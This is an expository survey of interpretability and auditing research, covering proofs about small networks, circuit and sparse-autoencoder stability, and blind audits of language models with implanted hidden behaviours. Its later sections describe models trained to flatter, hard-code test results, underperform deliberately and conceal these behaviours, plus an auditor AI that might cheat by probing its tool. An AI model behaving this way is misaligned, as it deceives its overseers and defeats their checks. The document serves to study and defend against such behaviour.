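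Their evidence supports using proofs to grade interpretations. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that the explanation described more accurately, which were those whose attention was closer to a single direction. But the networks were tiny and the task had a known answer. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights.

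### A dispute over group multiplication

Such grading is most useful when two explanations compete. Researchers have trained networks to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. This is an example of group multiplication, of which modular addition is a simpler case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) each gave an apparently valid explanation of the same network, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent.

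Chughtai and colleagues say that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues say that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 2, and combines the permutations' coset memberships to narrow down the answer.

It is easy to see how both could fit the same behaviour. Write each permutation $a$ as a matrix $P_a$ of zeros and ones that moves the objects around. A network that multiplies matrices could give candidate $c$ the score

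$$\mathrm{tr}(P_a P_b P_c^{-1}),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. With five objects, the right answer scores 5. For any other candidate, the score is the number of objects that it puts in the right place. A network that used cosets could check each object's destination separately and award a point for each match, which gives every candidate exactly the same score. We would have to look inside the network to tell these methods apart.

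Wu and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to test the two earlier explanations. They found further structure in the weights, which partly unified the two, and built a verifier from their own description. The verifier ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained to compose permutations of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

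This is good evidence that the earlier accounts left out something important, but it doesn't prove them false, because someone might find a cleverer proof based on one of them. The new explanation also failed to give such a strong guarantee for more than half of the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider compact proofs a promising way to choose between explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi is not neutral, as he contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

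### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior may avoid the problem of accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been developing this approach. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the basic idea, which is to assume that two quantities are unrelated until you find a reason to think otherwise, and then revise the estimate.

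We can try this on the network $y = h_1 - h_2$. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we want to know how much $y$ varies. The variance of $h_1$ is about 0.083 and that of $h_2$ about 0.026. If we presume that they are independent, the variances add up to 0.109, which is a typical deviation of 0.33. We then notice that both units rise with $x$. Their covariance is about 0.042, and correcting for it gives

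$$0.109 - 2 \times 0.042 \approx 0.026,$$

a typical deviation of 0.16, which is the true value. The first estimate was wrong because it missed some structure, and a fact about the network's internals corrected it. The method would also handle the hundred small errors more sensibly. It would put their total at about 0.1 unless it found a reason for them to line up.

In 2025 ARC adopted the standard that such estimates should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. This is a demanding test because random sampling works without any understanding of the network. But a million random samples will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas an estimate derived from the weights could in principle reveal it. In 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as test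 cases that nobody had yet fully explained. The method is still a long way from being useful for a large language model.

An estimate also lacks the main advantage of a proof. If the network contains a connection that nobody has noticed, the estimate may be badly wrong without our knowing. This matters most if someone has hidden the connection on purpose.

### Limits on any method

Compact proofs and structural estimates both depend on first finding the relevant structure. One such structure is a circuit, a part of a network that carries out a given behaviour. One behaviour may have several circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that for ordinary layered networks, many versions of the search for a circuit are computationally intractable, and that for many of these, even finding an approximate answer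 is intractable. Some more modest questions about circuits can be solved efficiently.

As with Reluplex, these results describe the worst case. A search that is intractable in general may be feasible for the networks that training produces, just as today's verifiers solve all the ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each. But this is less reassuring if someone has designed the network to resist inspection, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some hidden behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient audit.

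## Tests of whether interpretability tools give one answer

Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only because they already had an explanation of the network. Researchers get such explanations from a few tools, which they also use on networks far too large for proofs. A simple way to test a tool is to apply it several times to the same trained network. Any differences between the results come from the tool or how someone used it, because the network hasn't changed.

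### How the main tools work

To train a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, a researcher freezes the network, records its hidden activations $h(x)$ for many labelled inputs, and fits the probability $\sigma(w\cdot h(x)+b)$ to the labels, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the probe works on new inputs, the layer contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use that information. For example, we could add a third hidden unit to network B from the XOR example, set it equal to $x_1$, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could then predict $x_1$ perfectly, although deleting the unit would not change any output.

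Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input to test whether the network uses it. In network B, the input (1, 1) gives the hidden values (2, 1) and an output of $2 - 2\times 1 = 0$, while (0, 1) gives the hidden values (1, 0). If we run (1, 1) but take the second hidden unit's value from (0, 1), the output becomes 2. So this unit keeps the output at 0 when both inputs are on. Researchers corrupt one activation in a working run to test whether it is necessary, and restore one activation in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient.

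Patching can also put a network into states it never reaches by itself, such as the hidden values (2, 0) in network B, which none of the four XOR inputs produces. This problem matters more when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole unit. Suppose unit $p$ is 1 or −1 depending on the input but has no effect on the output, while unit $q$ would affect the output but is 0 on every input. If we patch the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from an input with $p=1$ into one with $p=-1$, we add 1 to both units. This sets $q$ to 1 and changes the output, although the network never uses this pathway in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues warned of such illusions in 2023.

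Researchers accept a part of the network as a circuit if it still produces the behaviour when they remove everything else. "Removing" can mean setting the other activations to zero, to their averages, or to their values on a corrupted input. In a transformer, the parts are usually attention heads and blocks of ordinary hidden units, joined by connections called edges. ACDC, an automated method, goes through the edges one by one and deletes edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

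$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p \,\|\, p_{C\setminus e}\bigr) < \tau.$$

Here $p$ is the full network's output distribution and $p_{C\setminus e}$ is the distribution without the edge. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Faster methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients and keep the edges with the highest scores.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

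$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i(x)\,a_i, \qquad u(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{relu}(W(h(x)-b))\bigr).$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions $a_i$ to minimise the average of

$$\Bigl\lVert h(x) - b - \sum_i u_i(x)\,a_i \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

Other versions add a penalty $\lambda\sum_i u_i(x)$ instead of fixing $k$. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, so a feature can be useful for reconstruction even if the network never uses it.

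### Every explanation of a small XOR network

It is easy to build a network that has two correct explanations. Suppose networks A and B compute XOR in different ways. We can combine them by giving both the same inputs, adding their outputs, and counting any total above 0.5 as a 1. The combined network computes XOR, and it still does if we delete all of A's hidden units or all of B's. It therefore contains two circuits with no hidden units in common, either of which is sufficient by itself.

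In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in trained networks. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. They looked for explanations made of logic gates (such as AND and OR), and the network was small enough for them to list them all. They used the two approaches that researchers usually take.

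The first route is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tried every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they listed the ways to assign logic gates to its units that were consistent with the units' activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The second route is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, using a form of patching called an interchange intervention. Suppose we think network B computes "at least one input is on, and not both", with $h_2$ representing "both". We run the network on (0, 1), but give $h_2$ the value it has on (1, 1). With the same swap, the algorithm outputs 0. The network outputs $1 - 2 = -1$, which counts as 0, so they agree. An algorithm passes if it agrees with the network for every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tested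 only two candidate algorithms on their XOR network. Both passed, and they could be located in the network in 159 different ways.

They then trained many networks on simple logic tasks and widened both hidden layers from two units to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first route, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The counts from the first route are too low, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network and didn't consider gates spread over several units.

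Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Keeping only the simplest explanations also left more than one. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These totals overstate how much the explanations differ about what the network does, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. In our combined network, a researcher who found A's circuit and another who found B's would both be right, unless they claimed to have found the only circuit.

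### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a circuit search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers ran the search algorithm ACDC three times for each of five sets of words, which differed in how common the words were. They did this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

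In the largest model, two circuits found with words from the same frequency band shared only 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and circuits found with words from different bands shared 36.6%. Circuits still worked about as well on examples from another run in the same band as on examples from their own run. For each model, accuracy on the other run's examples was between 99.0% and 101.7% of accuracy on the circuit's own.

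Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested adding the edges that ACDC selected for only one set of words to those it selected for all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others, so the added edges were useful but not specialised to that set. The edges selected for at least three sets recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

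The method can detect real specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct tests had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

The circuits in the Pythia models were only approximately interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

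Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis itself. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale combined seven choices that a competent analyst could defend:

- the objective used to find the circuit
- how to replace removed activations
- how to corrupt the input
- the metric for judging the circuit
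- the threshold for accepting it
- the wording of the prompts
- the seed, which here selects the prompts

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined edges.

Mahale then asked what this would mean for the technical documentation of high-risk systems, which the EU's AI Act requires to describe a system's general logic. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is small, medium or large. The most common statement was "early layers, large circuit", for 41% of circuits, followed by "late layers, small circuit", for 28%. No provider has filed these statements, but they show how a filing could depend on the analyst.

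| What all analysts keep the same | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| How to replace removed activations | 70.1% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with only the layers in the statement | 27.1% |

Circuit size has the largest effect, but an analyst sets it only indirectly, through the other choices. At fixed sizes, circuits made of random edges led to different statements in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 27.5% for the real circuits. So the tool's results do reflect something about the model, but two analysts could easily report different things.

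### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale also concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60% of the time, which is very close to what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Mahale's results differ partly because Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same method and settings throughout, and chose settings that made the circuits work well. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, so many of the small ones hardly did the task and couldn't be interchangeable with circuits that did.

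Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar when they changed their own method. In the four larger models, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits found from gradients with the same number of edges recovered only 2–15%. When they set removed activations to zero, the accuracy of circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance.

The two studies also measure agreement differently. The ACDC circuits were right on about 88% of examples in the largest model and 96% in the 410-million-parameter one. If two circuits made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on

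$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 79\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.96^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 92\%$$

of examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement between 78% and 93%, which is about what unrelated mistakes would produce. Mahale's largest circuits agreed on 92% of examples, yet their kappa was also close to zero. So good circuits from either study may do the same job on average and still fail on different examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues have stronger evidence from swapping activations between runs with common and rare words. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time.

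Both studies are narrow. Mahale tested one model on one task and has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject–verb agreement and again found different circuits that worked on each other's words, but rare-word circuits did not show their earlier advantage.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

We can also keep the network and its activations fixed and change only the random seed used to train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, an open language model. Only about 30% of the features had a match in an SAE trained with another seed.

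In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured how this depends on dictionary size. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, and they allowed each feature only one match. This threshold is demanding, because even the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine below 0.1.

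| Features in dictionary | Features active per text ($k$) | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 48.5% |

The share of reproducible features falls, but their number keeps rising. Width may not account for the whole drop, because $k$ also doubles in the last row. When Peng and colleagues kept the smallest dictionary size and raised $k$ from 32 to 128, only 76.0% of the features matched the original ones.

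Very small dictionaries can be even more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into broad types. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched between runs. But 15 features can only give a broad summary, and an auditor looking for one rare behaviour would probably need many more.

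Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why some features recur. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. They prove that if the data contain varied enough combinations of these features, this list is essentially the only efficient one. Any shorter list that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features for some input.

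A real dictionary is too small to hold the whole list. If $p_i$ is the share of texts containing atom $i$, and we number the atoms from most to least common, they prove that a good dictionary of $m$ features recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

The sum covers the atoms that don't fit, so common atoms should appear in every good dictionary, while the rest may vary. In line with this, common features were more likely to have matches in all the larger dictionaries. But $C$ is an unspecified constant, so we can't use the theorem to identify which features of a given dictionary would appear in every good one. The proof also assumes that the atoms exist and that training gets close to the best possible loss.

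The theory also suggests what the unstable features might be. Suppose "pet", "dog" and "cat" each have their own direction, and a text about a dog contains "pet" plus "dog". A dictionary with only two features for these directions can store "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". It can then describe each text with one feature, but it has no feature for pets in general. Peng and colleagues saw this with words beginning with "a". In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature responded to 96% of words starting with "ab" as well as to other a-words. The most general a-feature responded to only 24% of the "ab" words in the 2,048-feature dictionary, but to 95% in the 131,072-feature dictionary. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest one.

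Two dictionaries can describe the same codes even if their individual features don't match. For example, all the codes for some topic might lie in one plane, at angles between 50° and 95°. One dictionary could have directions at 0° and 100°, and another at 48° and 148°. Both would reconstruct every code exactly with two features, but no direction in one has a cosine as high as 0.7 with any direction in the other, so comparing features one at a time would find no match. Comparing the planes they span would show perfect agreement.

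### Random labels and random networks

Even if a tool gives the same answer every time, the answer may not reflect anything the network learned. For example, a wide hidden layer with random weights and ReLU activations will almost always give the four XOR inputs linearly independent codes. A linear probe can then be trained to read XOR from that layer perfectly, or any of the other 15 ways to label the four inputs with 0s and 1s. Because the layer was never trained, the probe learned XOR during its own training, using the codes the random layer supplied.

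Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control for probing in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, such as parts of speech, its accuracy is poor evidence about the representation. They found that popular probes on an early language model failed this test, and that the layer with slightly better accuracy did worse on it. Shai and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the belief states among the inputs, and the fractal disappeared.

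Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, training them on Pythia models with random weights. They scored the features automatically, using language models to describe each feature and then predict from the description where it would activate. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from trained models.

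A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and that feature is easy to describe. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't prove that training the network created the feature. The features of trained networks may still be meaningful, since they may represent more abstract things that don't raise this score. Repeating the SAE with new seeds wouldn't show whether a feature came from training the network, because word features could recur reliably in a random network too. An auditor would have to run the random network as a separate control.

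### Agreement at a coarser level

Some of these disagreements may disappear if we describe the network in less detail. Researchers had already proposed a two-step mechanism for copying, in which some attention heads record which token came just before each position, and others use this record to find the earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what followed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 85–100% of this mechanism was in the edges common to all five sets of words. So their circuits support one explanation at the level of "find the earlier phrase and copy the next word", even though many of their edges differ.

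Shi and colleagues similarly call one test of agreement between models stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. Two models can therefore pass a weaker test and fail a stronger one without contradiction, for example by sharing neighbours but not distances. We can order explanations in much the same way, from the function a network computes, to the steps it takes, to the exact units that carry out those steps. Two explanations may agree on the function but differ on the steps and units.

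A coarse description may be stable because it contains very little information. In Mahale's study, all circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because they touched every component of the model. Networks A and B also share the same description at the coarsest level, since both compute XOR, but that description would not help an auditor predict their different outputs at (0.5, 0.5).

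Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. According to Méloux and colleagues, when Makelov and colleagues criticised patching along a direction, Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations could still predict and control the model's behaviour. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change a behaviour and can check the result, but less reassuring for someone who wants to certify how a model reaches its decisions.

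An auditor could still report the result of an intervention, such as "replacing this activation changed the answer on these 500 inputs", which is true whichever explanation is right. The auditor could also run a circuit search several times and report only the edges that recur in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. For broader claims, Mahale proposes listing the defensible choices in advance and reporting what share of them leads to the same conclusion. The loosest standard Mahale set in advance requires a share of at least 80%, and none of the statements in the study met it.

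An auditor needs only one confirmed lead to find a hidden behaviour, but claims that something is absent are much harder to defend. Suppose an auditor trains one dictionary of 32,768 features, finds none for deception, and concludes that the model doesn't represent deception. In Peng's test, nearly half the features in a dictionary of that size had no match when the seed changed, so a deception feature could easily appear in a dictionary the auditor never trained.

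## Blind audits of models with implanted behaviours

Running a tool repeatedly on one network shows whether the tool's results are stable, but not whether they are correct. To check that, researchers need a network whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they train a behaviour into a language model. They then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and compare the auditor's conclusions with what they implanted. Researchers call this test an auditing game and the model a model organism.

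The game tests a whole investigation. An auditor with a sparse autoencoder, for example, has to pick the relevant features from thousands, guess what behaviour they indicate, and check the guess by questioning the model. A tool may not help with this even if its output is accurate and stable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual measure as uplift, or how much more often the auditor succeeds with the tool than without it.

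The first auditors were people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In a second game that year, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such games produce very few results because people can't play again once they know the answer, whereas an AI investigator can start afresh every time.

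An AI investigator might also find the answer by cheating. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* describes precautions against this. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could query medical models only through a tool, which also added the planted flaw. The experimenters removed any trace of the flaw from the tool's error messages, recorded every call, and read those in which the auditor tried to look inside the tool.

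### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hard-codes the expected test results for impossible programming problems and presents this as a complete solution.

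They implanted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. They also trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger version of this training. The 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two versions of the training against admitting them make 56 models.

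The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and give it instructions, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each set of tools was tested in 16 runs on each target model, for a total of 896 runs per set.

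With three of the black-box tools, the investigator can make the model continue plain text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words the investigator chooses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three text tools, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain-text continuation, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
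| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three text tools didn't help when the investigator wrote the prompts, but they became the best tools in the benchmark when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The helper and the investigator were both Claude Haiku 4.5, so the helper wasn't more capable. Some of the gain may come from extra work, because the 25,000-token limit didn't count tool output, which included the helper's prompts.

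The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens (which turns activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words) and two kinds of steering, which add a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. On the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against admitting it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models. White-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points on models that had learned from conversations.

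The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and had received the stronger training. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across all the tool sets was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest models.

Under the benchmark's scoring, an investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one right one still succeeds. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

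Even without false alarms, these success rates would make a clean result weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has one. If an audit finds 58.0% of such behaviours, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having one. If the audit finds 22.2%, the chance is 8.0%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the audit.

### Why good evidence did not always help

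Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, but they clearly helped with one behaviour, expressing scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper model.

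No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the investigator used prompts from the helper to have the model write the user's messages, the model generated messages from fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the conversation model, both with the weaker training.

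Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why a tool's evidence often didn't lead to a correct guess.

Investigators often failed to use the tool properly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, they never tried it. When they could choose the opening words of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

Tools could also distract investigators from questions that would have worked. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and investigators followed these false leads. On the easiest models, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

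The remaining problem was coming up with the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a good clue for someone who knows the answer, but investigators followed it up with general questions about puzzles and code. They also misread black-box evidence, taking one model's growing enthusiasm for flattery even though Petri's summaries described it directly. Researchers who already know the answer when they judge a tool's output will therefore tend to overestimate how much it would help someone who doesn't.

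### Activation oracles

One way to make activations easier to interpret is to have a language model describe them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy, or oracle, receives a question such as "Is this statement true?" together with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the original model to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

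$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 20)$, then $h$ has length 5 and the result is $(3, 9)$. So the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering questions about the instructions a model had received
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text
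- predicting the words before or after the place the activations came from

All these activations came from the ordinary model. The researchers then used the oracle on fine-tuned versions of that model, which were not part of the oracle's training.

In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. The oracle also beat the white-box methods at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its user. A black-box method did better than the oracle on one of these three tasks. On a fourth task, identifying the kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, the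 oracle tied with an existing white-box method, and both did slightly better than black-box methods.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reach a right answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations, in which case the auditor could have just read the text. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by testing for facts that never appeared in the prompt. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14%. The oracle is therefore extracting something from the activations, but its answer to any one question is unreliable. It also usually answers even when it has little basis for doing so, and it doesn't show how it reached its answer.

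Natural language autoencoders, a related tool, also describe activations in words, and are trained to write descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether reconstruction scores separate true descriptions from false ones. A true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions in which one, two or four claims had been made false, it scored higher in only 56–64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. More training may not fix this, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on every test improved early in training, but that long training could make it worse on some auditing tasks.

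### Whether implanted behaviours are realistic

Implanting a behaviour may leave traces that a naturally acquired one would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 unrelated web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average change in the activations:

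$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over texts of } \bigl(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\bigr).$$

For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, this average translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. The average would contain almost no sign of the implanted topic if fine-tuning affected only texts about that topic.

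Minder and colleagues gave an AI investigator information about activation differences for 33 fine-tuned models. With five questions to each model, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. With the differences but no questions, it did so in 82%.

Overfitting seems to cause the trace. If all the training texts are about one topic, a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When the researchers removed the direction $\bar\delta_j$, the loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training texts removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the implanted belief. Broad training to make a model a good chat assistant left little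 or no trace, so this method might not help an auditor looking for an accidental side effect of such training.

These traces make it harder to compare white-box and black-box tools fairly. None of AuditBench's white-box tools compares a model with its earlier version, so its results may understate what an auditor with both versions could find. But some of the additional findings would come from the traces left by implanting the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged more diffusely.

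Training can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. In the first release of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs for the stronger version mistakenly rewarded the model for writing the user's side of the conversation. Invented user messages then appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts checked, almost all from these models. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

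The training method matters even when all the models show the intended behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. They audited 163 such models and measured how often each model's written reasoning stated the bias when its answer was biased. The correlation between this rate and the success of black-box audits was 0.79. The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, so part of the correlation may come from the type of bias.

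A black-box method may therefore score highly only because the models readily describe their own behaviour. *Pando* (2026), another set of test models, controls for this by including some models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some trained to give false explanations and some trained to give none. When the explanations were truthful, black-box questioning did at least as well as every white-box method. However, Wang and colleagues found that one of these models, which had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An audit of such a model could fail because training had damaged its ability to explain its decisions, even if it was concealing nothing.

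White-box tools had mixed results on the medical models. All three that Wang and colleagues tested helped with the race bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Models that had kept more of their original abilities were not consistently easier or harder to audit. A white-box tool found more of the bias in race-bias models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less in gender-bias models with better chat quality (−0.40). The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations, so they don't prove that damage to a model changes the result of an audit.

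The two groups also disagree about how to make better test models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made a model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons, and that these models' activations had almost no readable traces even before the mixing. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In one age-bias model, moving the weights a fifth of the way back to the original left the rate of biased answers about the same.

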